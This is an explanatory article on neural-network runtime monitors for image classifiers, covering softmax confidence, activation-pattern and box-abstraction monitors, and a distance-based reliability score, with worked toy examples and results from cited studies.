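# Distance-based reliability scores and accept-or-reject verdicts in neural-network monitoring

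## What does a neural-network monitor do?

A neural-network monitor is a program that runs alongside a neural network and judges whether each prediction is safe to use. The network is usually an image classifier, which assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Most interest in monitors comes from people who want to use such networks in cars, surgical robots and aircraft, where a wrong label can injure someone. When the monitor gives a warning, the rest of the system can ignore the label and fall back on a second sensor or a human.

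A neural-network monitor works outside the classifier and supplies an answer the classifier cannot give, "do not know". Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) observe in *Outside the Box* that a classifier must by definition output one of the classes it learned in training. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the example of a frog shown to a network that only distinguishes cats from dogs. The network will output "cat" or "dog", and more training on cats and dogs will not change that.

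### What the monitor reads

A neural network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron is a number, computed as a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and usually passed through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The network takes pixels as input, and its last layer has one number per class, the largest of which determines the prediction. The layers in between are called hidden layers. The monitors discussed here read the values of all the neurons in one hidden layer, the feature layer, for the current input. That list of values is the input's feature vector.

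Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose feature layer has only two neurons, so every feature vector is a point in the plane. Four training inputs of one class have feature vectors (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). Five inputs of the other class have feature vectors with a first value of at most 0.04 and a second between 0.27 and 0.39. A new input at (0.9, 0.1) would be far from both groups, and therefore suspicious whichever class the network predicted. The same idea applies to real feature layers, which have many more neurons.

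All of this relies on feature vectors being similar within a class and different between classes. Henzinger and colleagues state this as an assumption, and only for layers close to the output. The usual reason, given in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021), is that early layers respond to generic features of an image, while late layers specialise in telling the training classes apart and tend to lose information that does not help with that task. This helps the late layers' feature vectors cluster by class, but the lost information may include whatever would have marked a frog as neither cat nor dog.

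*Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) defines a monitor as a function that takes an input and the class the network predicted for it, and assesses whether the prediction is correct. The assessment can be either an accept-or-reject verdict or a number. The paper's own monitor computes a distance score, which grows as the feature vector moves away from what is typical of the predicted class, so a higher score means a less reliable prediction. The monitor needs the predicted class because a feature vector that is typical of a 3 does not support the label 8.

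A monitor can turn a score into a verdict by warning whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold. According to *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), most published methods produce a continuous score and leave the threshold for later. The original box monitor gives a verdict directly, by checking whether a feature vector lies inside a region seen in training.

In guidance summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes monitoring of a network's input, its output and its internal representation. The paper describes a monitor for the internal representation as still missing. That seems to give too little credit to the hidden-layer monitors that researchers had been publishing since 2019, although those only check whether neuron values are typical,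 not whether the features the task needs are present.

### What can go wrong with a prediction

Predictions fail for different reasons, which Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) classify in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. The most ordinary is a mistake on familiar material. The best image classifiers they list reach about 91% accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, so they mislabel roughly one test image in eleven even though the test contains nothing unusual.

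An input is novel when its true class is not among those the network learned. The survey's example is a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network learned its classes from Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with no class for dogs. The network has no correct class to choose, so responding to the warning by trying to get a better guess from it is pointless.

A familiar class can also appear under changed conditions. A failing camera adds noise or shifts pixels, and fog, snow or darkness alters the whole scene. The objects themselves can change too, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people in winter coats. A backup camera helps when the sensor is faulty, but not when the objects look different.

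The remaining cause is deliberate manipulation. An attacker alters an input so that the network fails with high confidence, for instance by painting black lines on a road, which the network mistakes for a lane. Ferreira and colleagues expect such attacks to fool generic monitors and recommend dedicated defences.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

A neural-network monitor could detect either out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, or wrong predictions. People easily confuse the two because networks tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs, but Guérin and colleagues define the difference precisely.

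Let f(x) be the class that the network predicts for input x, and let Ω(x) be the true class. A perfect detector of wrong predictions warns exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). A perfect detector of unusual inputs warns exactly when x lies outside the distribution that produced the training data. Only the first definition depends on f, so replacing the network with a better one requires changing the first detector but not the second.

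A monitor that detects unusual inputs can reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs until a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%. Even at that extreme setting, the network correctly labelled a picture of a cat, so rejecting the picture as unusual would discard a correct answer. The same network also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. A perfect detector of unusual inputs would accept all 127 errors, because training images are familiar to the network.

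Novelties are a special case because the network's predictions about them are always wrong. A perfect novelty detector therefore never discards a correct prediction, but it need not catch mistakes on the known classes.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that the real goal is to detect errors and that detecting unusual inputs is only a stand-in for it. This is hard to dispute for a safety monitor. Errors are also better defined, because anyone with the true label can check whether a prediction was wrong, while nobody can say precisely how much brightening makes a photograph unusual. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) treat both targets as complementary to a third, which is detecting inputs from outside the operating conditions that the engineers specified, such as the wrong weather or the wrong approach angle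 for a landing system.

Researchers still test monitors on one target, either errors or unfamiliar inputs, while hoping they will also catch the other. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticizes evaluations for still handling familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods tuned to find unusual inputs did worse at finding errors. Anyone reading a monitoring result therefore needs to know which of the two the experimenters counted.

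### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor sorts predictions into two groups, so the ordinary measures for two-way classifiers apply to it. Dang and colleagues treat a warning as the positive outcome. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and its monitor responds as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Monitor warns | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 80 (true positives) | 20 (missed errors) | 100 |
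| Prediction correct | 45 (false warnings) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of wrong predictions that triggered a warning (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of correct predictions that triggered a warning (45 out of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of warnings that were for wrong predictions (80 out of 125, or 64%).

Precision depends heavily on how often the network errs. If the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 predictions are wrong, the monitor produces 8 justified warnings and about 50 false ones, a precision of roughly 14%. The monitor is no worse than before, but an operator who has to respond to the warnings may find it less useful because most of them are false.

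Precision is also the only one of the three measures that an operator can calculate during use. Kueffner and colleagues point out that people look up the true label only for the inputs that the monitor reports. The operator therefore can't count the 20 errors that the monitor missed.

For monitors that give a score, each threshold produces its own table. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds gives the ROC curve. Most papers report the area under this curve, the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, note that the AUROC can be read more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

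The table gives an AUROC if "warn" counts as a high score and "accept" as a low one. Pairing each of the 100 wrong predictions with each of the 900 correct ones gives 90,000 pairs. In 80 × 855 = 68,400 of them, the monitor warned about the wrong prediction and accepted the correct one, which is the right order. In another 20,700, it gave both predictions the same verdict, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore (68,400 + 10,350) / 90,000 = 87.5%. A graded score can break the ties, but not necessarily in the right order.

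The AUROC involves no choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a monitor needs a threshold to accept or reject. Dang and colleagues warn that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but does not ensure that anyone can find it easily. When a paper aims to detect unusual inputs, those inputs are its positives, so an AUROC of 95% does not measure how many ordinary mistakes the monitor would catch.

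### The softmax score

Before building anything on hidden layers, it is worth asking whether the network's own output already contains a usable reliability number. Most classifiers turn the class scores in their last layer into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For three classes with scores o₁, o₂ and o₃, the probability of the first is

p₁ = exp(o₁) / (exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + exp(o₃)).

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax score, often called the network's confidence. Unlike a distance score, it is meant to be higher for more reliable predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as the baseline that any more sophisticated monitor should beat.

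Softmax makes the probabilities sum to one over the known classes. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls this the closed-world assumption, since it leaves no probability for anything else. Scores of 5, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 98.7%, and so do scores of −5, −10 and −10, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Weak evidence for every class can therefore produce near certainty about one of them. The exponential makes this worse by turning modest differences into large ratios. Confidences in current networks cluster near 100%. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier whose median confidence exceeded 99.999%.

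A network can thus be highly confident about a novel input even when it is working correctly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can label it a cat or a dog with great confidence. Softmax measures how clearly the evidence favours one known label over another, not whether any known label applies. Li and colleagues also found that ImageNet photographs containing several labelled objects get low confidence, although they are entirely familiar.

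In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings a ReLU network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%. They note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

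In practice, the softmax score is a better monitor than all this suggests. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. But most real digits scored even higher, and the AUROC was 90% for telling noise from digits and 97% for telling wrong digit predictions from correct ones. The scores therefore rank inputs usefully, even though they are misleading as probabilities. Pearce and colleagues report AUROCs between 75% and 99% for detecting unusual inputs across datasets and networks. The score does worse on harder tests. Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar ImageNet pictures, and on average across 14 networks, more than 60% of the out-of-distribution pictures were accepted too.

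Pearce and colleagues also explain what a monitor could gain by reading the feature vector directly. Softmax confidence drops only near a boundary between classes, so a novel input stands out only if its feature vector is closer to a boundary than nearly all the training data. A score that measures how typical the vector is can pick out a novel input anywhere outside the clusters that the training data formed. If an airplane's feature vector is deep on the dog side of the boundary but far from any dog in the training data, softmax gives it full confidence, while its distance from the dogs is large. If the vector is among the dogs, neither score can help, because both use the same feature vector.

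## How does an accept-or-reject monitor reach its verdict?

An accept-or-reject monitor keeps a record of the feature vectors the network produced on its training data and warns when a new vector does not fit that record. The record has to be less detailed than a list of exact vectors, because a new input almost never reproduces the same numbers, so the designer must decide how much detail to discard. One early design keeps only whether each neuron was on or off, while the box monitor keeps the range of values each neuron took.

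### On/off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) monitor a ReLU layer near the output. They count a neuron as on if its value is above zero and off otherwise, so a layer of 40 neurons turns each input into a string of 40 ones and zeros. They treat this string as a rough record of which high-level features the network found in the image.

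The monitor is built by running the trained network over its training data once more. For each class, the patterns of all the images that the network correctly assigned to it form the class's comfort zone. During use, the monitor checks whether the current pattern is in the comfort zone of the predicted class and warns if it is not.

Patterns from training alone make the zone too narrow, so Cheng and colleagues widen it by Hamming distance, the number of positions where two patterns differ. If a zone contains only the pattern 001, a permitted distance γ of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. A distance of 2 also adds 111, 100 and 010, which leaves 110 as the only pattern that triggers a warning. In a layer of 40 neurons, each recorded pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2, so the zone grows quickly.

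The monitor stores each zone as a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks one neuron at a time and lets patterns share their common parts. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, no matter how many patterns the zone contains. But these diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the score of the class in question and let the rest take any value.

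The monitor was tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that mislabelled 1.19% of the test images. The table converts the reported percentages into counts per 10,000 images, of which the network mislabelled 119.

| Permitted distance γ | Warnings | Warnings about wrong predictions | Precision | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 11% | 69% |
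| 1 | 201 | 44 | 22% | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 32% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at γ = 2 the monitor gives no warning 99.4% of the time and that nearly a third of its warnings are justified, but it also misses 100 of the 119 errors.

The trade-off was better on German traffic signs, where the monitor covered only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the warning rate from 33% to 4.6% and raised precision from 10% to 55%. These percentages are consistent with a test on 240 images in which 79 warnings caught 8 errors at γ = 0 and 11 warnings caught 6 at γ = 3. With so few errors, one more or one fewer would change the result noticeably.

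An on/off pattern discards most of the information in a feature vector. In the toy network with two neurons, all four vectors of the class around (0.4, 0.48) have both neurons on. The point (0.9, 0.1) also has both neurons on, so the monitor would accept it as a member of that class even though it is far from every training example.

### Boxes

Henzinger and colleagues borrowed their alternative from program analysis, where a tool often tracks the interval that contains a variable instead of its exact value. They build the monitor for each class in three steps:

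1. Run the trained network over the training data and collect the feature vectors of the images that it correctly assigned to the class. Their experiments suggested that leaving out misclassified images reduces the number of missed errors.
2. Divide these vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that the squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centre add up to as little as possible. The number of clusters rises from one until another cluster would improve this sum by less than a chosen fraction τ.
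3. Put the smallest possible box around each cluster by recording the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

When a new input arrives, the network predicts a class and the monitor compares the feature vector with that class's boxes. The monitor accepts the prediction if at least one box contains the vector and warns otherwise. A box for d neurons is stored as 2d numbers, regardless of how many training images were used to build it.

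The toy example has two classes, A and B, with one cluster each. Class A has the vectors (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so its box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for neuron 1 and from 0.45 to 0.51 for neuron 2. Class B's box runs from 0 to 0.04 for neuron 1 and from 0.27 to 0.39 for neuron 2.

Now suppose the network predicts A for two new inputs. One has the feature vector (0.54, 0.48). Neuron 2 is within its range, but neuron 1 is 0.02 too high, so the monitor warns. The other has the vector (0.04, 0.30), which is 0.26 too low for neuron 1 and 0.15 too low for neuron 2, and the monitor warns again. The verdict is the same for a near miss and for a vector in the middle of the other class's territory. (The pairing of (0.04, 0.30) with A is artificial. One of B's training images has exactly this vector, and the rest of the network would turn the same vector into the same label.)

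Clustering matters because one box around scattered vectors contains a lot of empty space. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) measure the effect of clustering by dividing the single large box into a grid, with as many slices along each side as there are vectors. In their example with five vectors in the plane, the boxes of two clusters touch only 7 of the 25 grid cells. A new vector in any of the other 18 cells would pass with the one large box but trigger a warning with the two small ones.

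k-means may not be the best way to form the clusters. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, compared several methods in a graded successor to the box monitor. k-means did worse than complete linkage, which merges clusters according to their two most distant members and so avoids long, thin ones. More clusters helped on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer images of each, they slightly hurt the detection of unusual images that resembled the training data, probably because small clusters give unreliable minimum and maximum values.

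### What the boxes guarantee

Henzinger and colleagues state that their monitor accepts every input used to build it. This is true because each box contains the vectors it was drawn around. The monitor may still reject training images that the network misclassified, since those were not used to draw the boxes.

The other proposition applies only to a box abstraction that has converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge any box. A converged monitor accepts every correct prediction, so if it warns, the input does not belong to the predicted class.

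Convergence covers every possible input of the known classes, including a 3 in strange handwriting or a stop sign covered in snow, so no finite training set can establish it. Even a converged monitor can miss errors, because the feature vector of an input from an unknown class may fall inside a box of the predicted class.

A rough calculation shows how much data is needed to get near convergence. Suppose a class has one box built from n training inputs, and new inputs come from the same distribution. A neuron's new value falls outside its recorded range only if it is the largest or smallest of n + 1 values, which has a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). For d neurons, the probability that at least one is out of range is at most 2d/(n + 1). With 6,000 digits per class and 40 neurons, this limit is 1.3%. With 900 traffic signs per class and 84 neurons, it is 19%. The rate of false warnings can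 exceed these limits if the class is split into several tighter boxes, or if the network responds differently to its training images than to new ones.

When Cheng and colleagues' monitor reports an unseen pattern, that pattern is guaranteed not to have occurred in training. They expect this guarantee to make certification easier, but it does not cover whether the prediction is wrong. On MNIST with γ = 0, 684 of the 766 warnings were about correct predictions.

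### How well the boxes worked

Henzinger and colleagues created novelties by training each network on only some of a dataset's classes and then testing it on all of them. They varied the number of known classes from two up to all but one. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, and the German traffic signs, which have 43 classes. They compared the boxes with on/off patterns and with a monitor that warns when the softmax score is below a threshold of 0.9 or 0.99.

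The softmax monitor did poorly when the network was trained on few classes, even after Henzinger and colleagues adjusted its thresholds for the number of classes. When trained on three classes of clothing, the network gave most pictures a probability near zero for at least one class and often for two, and it tended to do the same for clothing from classes outside its training. The researchers called the boxes' performance at detecting novelties remarkable. Combining the two monitors brought no clear improvement.

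They also simulated convergence by enlarging the boxes to include the test images of the known classes. This necessarily eliminated the false warnings, because the monitor always accepts inputs used to build it. The monitor still often detected almost as many novelties as before, so the boxes could grow to fit the known classes without also taking in the unknown ones.

For the traffic signs, Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters and enlarged every box by 10%, because having fewer than 1,000 training images per class left the boxes too far from convergence.

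The monitor usually checked several layers, with separate boxes for each, and accepted a prediction only if it passed the check at every layer. In a separate test on the last three hidden layers of the MNIST network, each added layer produced more warnings, and most of the additional warnings were justified. The last hidden layer was precise enough by itself when the network had been trained on many digit classes, but no single layer did as well as the combination when it had been trained on few.

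The running times, in seconds on an ordinary laptop, were as follows.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering the training vectors | 158.8 | 198.1 | 168.1 | 6.1 |
| Building the boxes | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.2 | 1.3 |
| Monitoring the whole test set | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 9.2 |

Monitoring took less than a millisecond per image in every case. The on/off monitor needed 17 seconds for the MNIST test images while watching a single layer of 40 neurons, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84. It took 48 seconds to build, which Henzinger and colleagues compare with 8 seconds for the boxes, but the 8 seconds exclude clustering. With clustering included, the boxes took more than three times as long to build. Construction time matters less than speed during use because construction happens only once.

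### Why boxes and not other shapes

Henzinger and colleagues tried two other shapes on MNIST. One was the ball, which was too coarse to detect much because it has the same radius in every direction, while neurons differ widely in how much their values vary. In the toy class A, for example, the vectors span 0.22 along neuron 1 but only 0.06 along neuron 2. Any ball that contains them is at least 0.22 wide in every direction, which is nearly four times their span along neuron 2.

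An octagon is a box with its corners cut off. It records the range of each neuron and the range of the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. The point (0.3, 0.51) is a corner of A's box, but the octagon excludes it because no training vector of A has a neuron 2 value so far above its neuron 1 value. This precision can catch more novelties, but it also produces more false warnings. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of neurons.

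Boxes in four layers detected more and gave fewer false warnings than octagons in one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The comparison favours the boxes because they covered three more layers, but it still supports using computing time to watch more layers rather than to build a more complicated shape.

### An independent test

Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, reimplemented the box monitor in a tool for tuning and comparing monitors, and got much worse results. For a network trained on MNIST digits, they searched at random for settings that would detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of the digits. The resulting monitor accepted 91% of the digits, but also all of the photographs and 99% of the pictures of clothing and of handwritten Japanese characters. It detected fewer novel inputs than a monitor that rejected 9% of inputs at random would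 have.

This probably reflects bad settings more than a flaw in the idea. When Azeem and colleagues tuned for the Japanese characters instead, the box monitor beat three competitors on most kinds of noisy and distorted digits. The new version also ran out of memory on CIFAR-10, which the original had handled on a laptop with 8 GB, so the implementations or networks may have differed too. Still, a carelessly tuned box monitor could detect almost nothing.

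Azeem and colleagues had to leave the box monitor out of their AUROC comparison because it has no single threshold to vary. Yahiaoui and colleagues also list the hard accept-or-reject decision as a limitation of the design because it makes the monitor difficult to compare with other detectors.

### Boxes for wrong behaviour

The box monitor ignores the training images that the network got wrong. Wu and colleagues use them to build a second set of boxes for each class, around the feature vectors of images that the network wrongly assigned to it. The monitor now has three possible answers:

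- It accepts if the vector lies in a box of correct behaviour and in no box of wrong behaviour.
- It answers "uncertainty" if the vector lies in both kinds of box.
- It rejects if the vector lies in no box of correct behaviour, whether or not a box of wrong behaviour contains it.

In one worked example, the network correctly assigned four images to a class, with feature vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). It wrongly assigned two more to the same class, with vectors (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). Clustering puts two of the correct vectors in a box near the origin and the other two in a box further out. The box of wrong behaviour lies in the gap between them. A new vector at (0.34, 0.33) falls inside that box, so the monitor rejects the classification.

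Without clustering, one large box would cover all four correct vectors and the entire box of wrong behaviour, so the verdict for (0.34, 0.33) would be "uncertainty". Wu and colleagues take frequent "uncertainty" verdicts as a sign that either the monitor's boxes are too coarse and need more clusters, or the network does not separate its correct and incorrect predictions at that layer.

Wu and colleagues tested 480 such monitors on 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, varying the class, the layer and the fineness of the clusters. False warnings were rare, but the monitors missed many errors and novelties, which they attribute to boxes that were too coarse. Finer clusters reduced the misses considerably. The best τ differed between digits, so choosing it separately for each class gave a better balance of precision and recall than using one value for all. The output layer worked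 best for MNIST, but the fourth-from-last layer was usually best for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST.

"Uncertainty" was rare on MNIST, and small clusters could usually eliminate it. Wu and colleagues warn that eliminating it this way can be meaningless, because a cluster with a single vector gives a box that no other vector will fit. A more accurate network also leaves fewer mistakes from which to build boxes for wrong behaviour. This network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 mistakes, or an average of about 14 for each of the ten classes. Boxes built from so few vectors can't describe wrong behaviour very fully.

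## How is the distance of an input and its predicted class computed?

The box monitor's verdict does not include how much larger a box would have to be to contain a rejected feature vector. Henzinger and colleagues showed in 2020 how to calculate this factor. It is the length of the straight line from the centre of the box to the vector, divided by the length of the part of that line inside the box. If the factor is 1.5, every side of the box has to become 1.5 times as long.

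In the toy example, class A's box is centred at (0.41, 0.48). The line from there to the rejected vector (0.54, 0.48) is 0.13 long and leaves the box after 0.11, where neuron 1 reaches its upper limit of 0.52. The ratio is 0.13 / 0.11 ≈ 1.18, so the box would have to grow by about 18% to reach the vector.

Given these ratios for all the rejected vectors, one can calculate what a monitor with larger boxes would have done. Henzinger and colleagues tried this on MNIST with five known and five unknown digits. Growing the boxes by 9% was enough to remove every false warning, and growing them further would only have made the monitor miss more novelties. (They use γ for both the full ratio and the growth, but their figure of 0.09 must be the growth, because multiplying a box's sides by 0.09 would shrink it.) The 9% depends on a single image, the correctly classified digit furthest outside its boxes,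 so a different set of images could easily give a different figure.

### Building the quantitative monitor

Kueffner and colleagues, extending a 2021 conference paper by Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, replaced the verdict with a distance score for vectors both inside and outside the boxes. They call the result a quantitative monitor. Like the box monitor, it is built starting from the feature vectors of each class.

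Principal component analysis (PCA) then usually replaces the neuron values in each vector with weighted sums of those values, called principal components. The first component follows the direction in which the vectors vary most. Each later component follows the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Keeping only the leading components shortens the vectors.

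PCA also changes the shape of the region a box covers. If two neurons' values rise and fall together, they lie along a diagonal, and a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes is mostly empty. A box with sides parallel to the principal components can be long and thin, following the diagonal. The octagons that Henzinger and colleagues tried address the same problem but require more computation.

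Kueffner and colleagues found that PCA tends to move the classes further apart, and that the monitor was less precise on MNIST without it. For CIFAR-10 they used kernel PCA, a variant that can also capture curved patterns. One drawback is that each component mixes many neurons, so a high score no longer shows which neuron had an unusual value.

Next, k-means divides each class's vectors into clusters, as in the box monitor. Instead of the lowest and highest values in each cluster, the quantitative monitor stores a centre c and a radius r, each with one number per component. The radius rᵢ is half the width of the cluster's box along component i. The distance of a new vector p from a cluster B is

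d(p, B) = maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ.

To compute the distance from p to a cluster, the monitor divides p's distance from the cluster's centre along each component by the radius for that component and keeps the largest result. If the predicted class has several clusters, its distance score is the smallest of the distances to them. The monitor warns if this score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1 by default, and Kueffner and colleagues raise it during operation.

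Dividing by the radius matters because neurons vary on different scales. The points (0.46, 0.48) and (0.41, 0.53) are both at Euclidean distance 0.05 from the centre of A's box. But the first is well within the usual range of neuron 1 and gets a score of 0.05 / 0.11 ≈ 0.45, while the second is outside the range of neuron 2 and gets 0.05 / 0.03 ≈ 1.67. Kueffner and colleagues report that Euclidean distance worked poorly in their experiments for this reason. The Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between neurons, would also solve this problem, but they prefer their own distance because it is more lightweight.

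They describe the monitor for a single layer and cite Henzinger and colleagues for the claim that using one layer typically works best. The earlier experiments only partly support this, since combining layers worked better for networks trained to recognize few digits.

### The toy example with scores

The toy network has only two neurons, so the calculation can skip PCA. Each class has one cluster, and for now its centre is the midpoint of its box.

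| | Centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (0.41, 0.48) | (0.11, 0.03) |
| Class B | (0.02, 0.33) | (0.02, 0.06) |

For the vector (0.04, 0.30) and class A, neuron 1 gives 0.37 / 0.11 ≈ 3.36 and neuron 2 gives 0.18 / 0.03 = 6, so the distance is 6. For the same vector and class B, neuron 1 gives 0.02 / 0.02 = 1 and neuron 2 gives 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5, so the distance is 1. The same calculation gives the distances for the other vectors.

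| Feature vector | Distance if the network predicts A | Distance if it predicts B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.48) | 0.09 | 19 |
| (0.54, 0.48) | 1.18 | 26 |
| (0.04, 0.30) | 6 | 1 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | 12.67 | 44 |

The box monitor rejected both (0.54, 0.48) and (0.04, 0.30) as members of A, but their distance scores differ. The first vector, a near miss, scores 1.18, while the second, which lies in B's region, scores 6.

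The score depends on both the input and the class the network predicts for it. The vector (0.04, 0.30) is acceptable for one class and very unusual for the other, so we cannot say how unusual it is until the network has predicted a class.

Kueffner and colleagues note that choosing the class with the smallest distance would give a new classifier, but for monitoring they use only the distance to the predicted class. If the score were based on the nearest class instead, it would be 1 for (0.04, 0.30), and the monitor would accept the vector even if the network had classified it as an A.

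The table also shows that the unit of distance differs between classes. Moving 0.02 along neuron 1 can change the distance to A by at most 0.18 but the distance to B by 1, because B's training vectors hardly vary along that neuron. A score of 3 may therefore be less worrying for one class than for another. This is a reason to give each class its own threshold, as Kueffner and colleagues do, although all their thresholds start at 1.

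### Taking the minimum over clusters

Clustering affects the score even more visibly than it affects the verdict. In Wu and colleagues' example, the four correct vectors are (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). A new vector, (0.34, 0.33), lies in the gap between them. If a single box encloses all four, the new vector is close to the box's midpoint and its distance is only 0.26. The monitor would score it as more typical than any of the four vectors used to build the box.

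With two clusters, the input is 4.36 from the cluster near the origin and 8 from the other. The score is the smaller distance, 4.36, so the monitor issues a warning.

Each cluster has its own radii, so a wide cluster can give a smaller distance than a narrow one whose centre is closer to the input in the ordinary sense. Kueffner and colleagues acknowledge that a widely spread cluster is more likely to give a novel input a low score, in which case the monitor misses it.

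### The distance and the size of the box

When the centre is the midpoint of the box, the distance equals the ratio that Henzinger and colleagues calculated. Let m be the midpoint, and let D be the distance of a vector p outside the box. The point a fraction t of the way from m to p has coordinates mᵢ + t(pᵢ − mᵢ). Each coordinate is t times as far from the midpoint as p's, so the point's distance is tD.

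The distance equals 1 at the edge of the box, so the line crosses the edge at t = 1/D. The part of the line inside the box is therefore 1/D of its total length, and dividing the total length by the length of this part gives D. The required growth is D − 1. For the vector (0.54, 0.48), D is 1.18 and the growth is 18%, as before. Henzinger and colleagues measured the line in Euclidean distance, but this does not change the ratio of two lengths along the same line.

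The points with a distance of at most 2 likewise form a box with the same midpoint and sides twice as long. In general, a threshold of t gives the same verdicts as a box monitor whose boxes are all t times their original size. The distance score can therefore reproduce the verdicts of box monitors of any size, including the original at t = 1. The 9% growth on MNIST corresponds to a threshold of 1.09, and the 10% that Henzinger and colleagues added for traffic signs corresponds to 1.1. Neither figure applies directly to a monitor that uses PCA, because its boxes have different sides.

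The equivalence also shows how large some scores are. A's box would contain (0.04, 0.30) only if its sides were six times as long. It would then run from −0.25 to 1.07 for neuron 1 and from 0.30 to 0.66 for neuron 2, and would contain four of B's five training vectors.

### Midpoint or mean?

The calculations so far use the midpoint of the box as the centre, but Kueffner and colleagues describe it as the cluster centre, which in k-means is normally the mean of the vectors. The two differ unless the vectors are balanced around the midpoint. Class A's midpoint is (0.41, 0.48) and its mean is (0.40, 0.48), and moving the centre by that 0.01 is enough to change verdicts.

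| Feature vector | From the midpoint | From the mean |
|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.45), training | 1 | 1 |
| (0.38, 0.51), training | 1 | 1 |
| (0.40, 0.48), training | 0.09 | 0 |
| (0.52, 0.48), training | 1 | 1.09 |
| (0.29, 0.48), new | 1.09 | 1 |

With the mean as centre and a threshold of 1, the monitor rejects the training vector (0.52, 0.48). It accepts (0.29, 0.48), although no training vector of A had such a low value for neuron 1. The region it accepts is the same size as the original box but shifted 0.01 to the left. In class B the mean is (0.012, 0.318), and two of the five training vectors score above 1, with 1.4 for (0.04, 0.30) and 1.2 for (0, 0.39).

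The quantitative monitor can therefore lose the box monitor's guarantee of accepting every input used to build it. A cluster's mean and all its vectors lie within the same box, so they are at most two radii apart along any component. A threshold of 2 would therefore always restore the guarantee, but it would double the length of every side. Defining the radius as the largest deviation from the mean would also restore it. For neuron 1 of class A, that radius is 0.12 instead of 0.11.

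The mean is still a good choice because Kueffner and colleagues chose the cluster centre so that most vectors would have a low distance, and an outlier can pull the midpoint away from most vectors. Suppose class A had a fifth training vector at (0.9, 0.48). The midpoint for neuron 1 would move to 0.60, even though the other four values are between 0.30 and 0.52. The mean would move only to 0.50, so those four would be closer to it on average.

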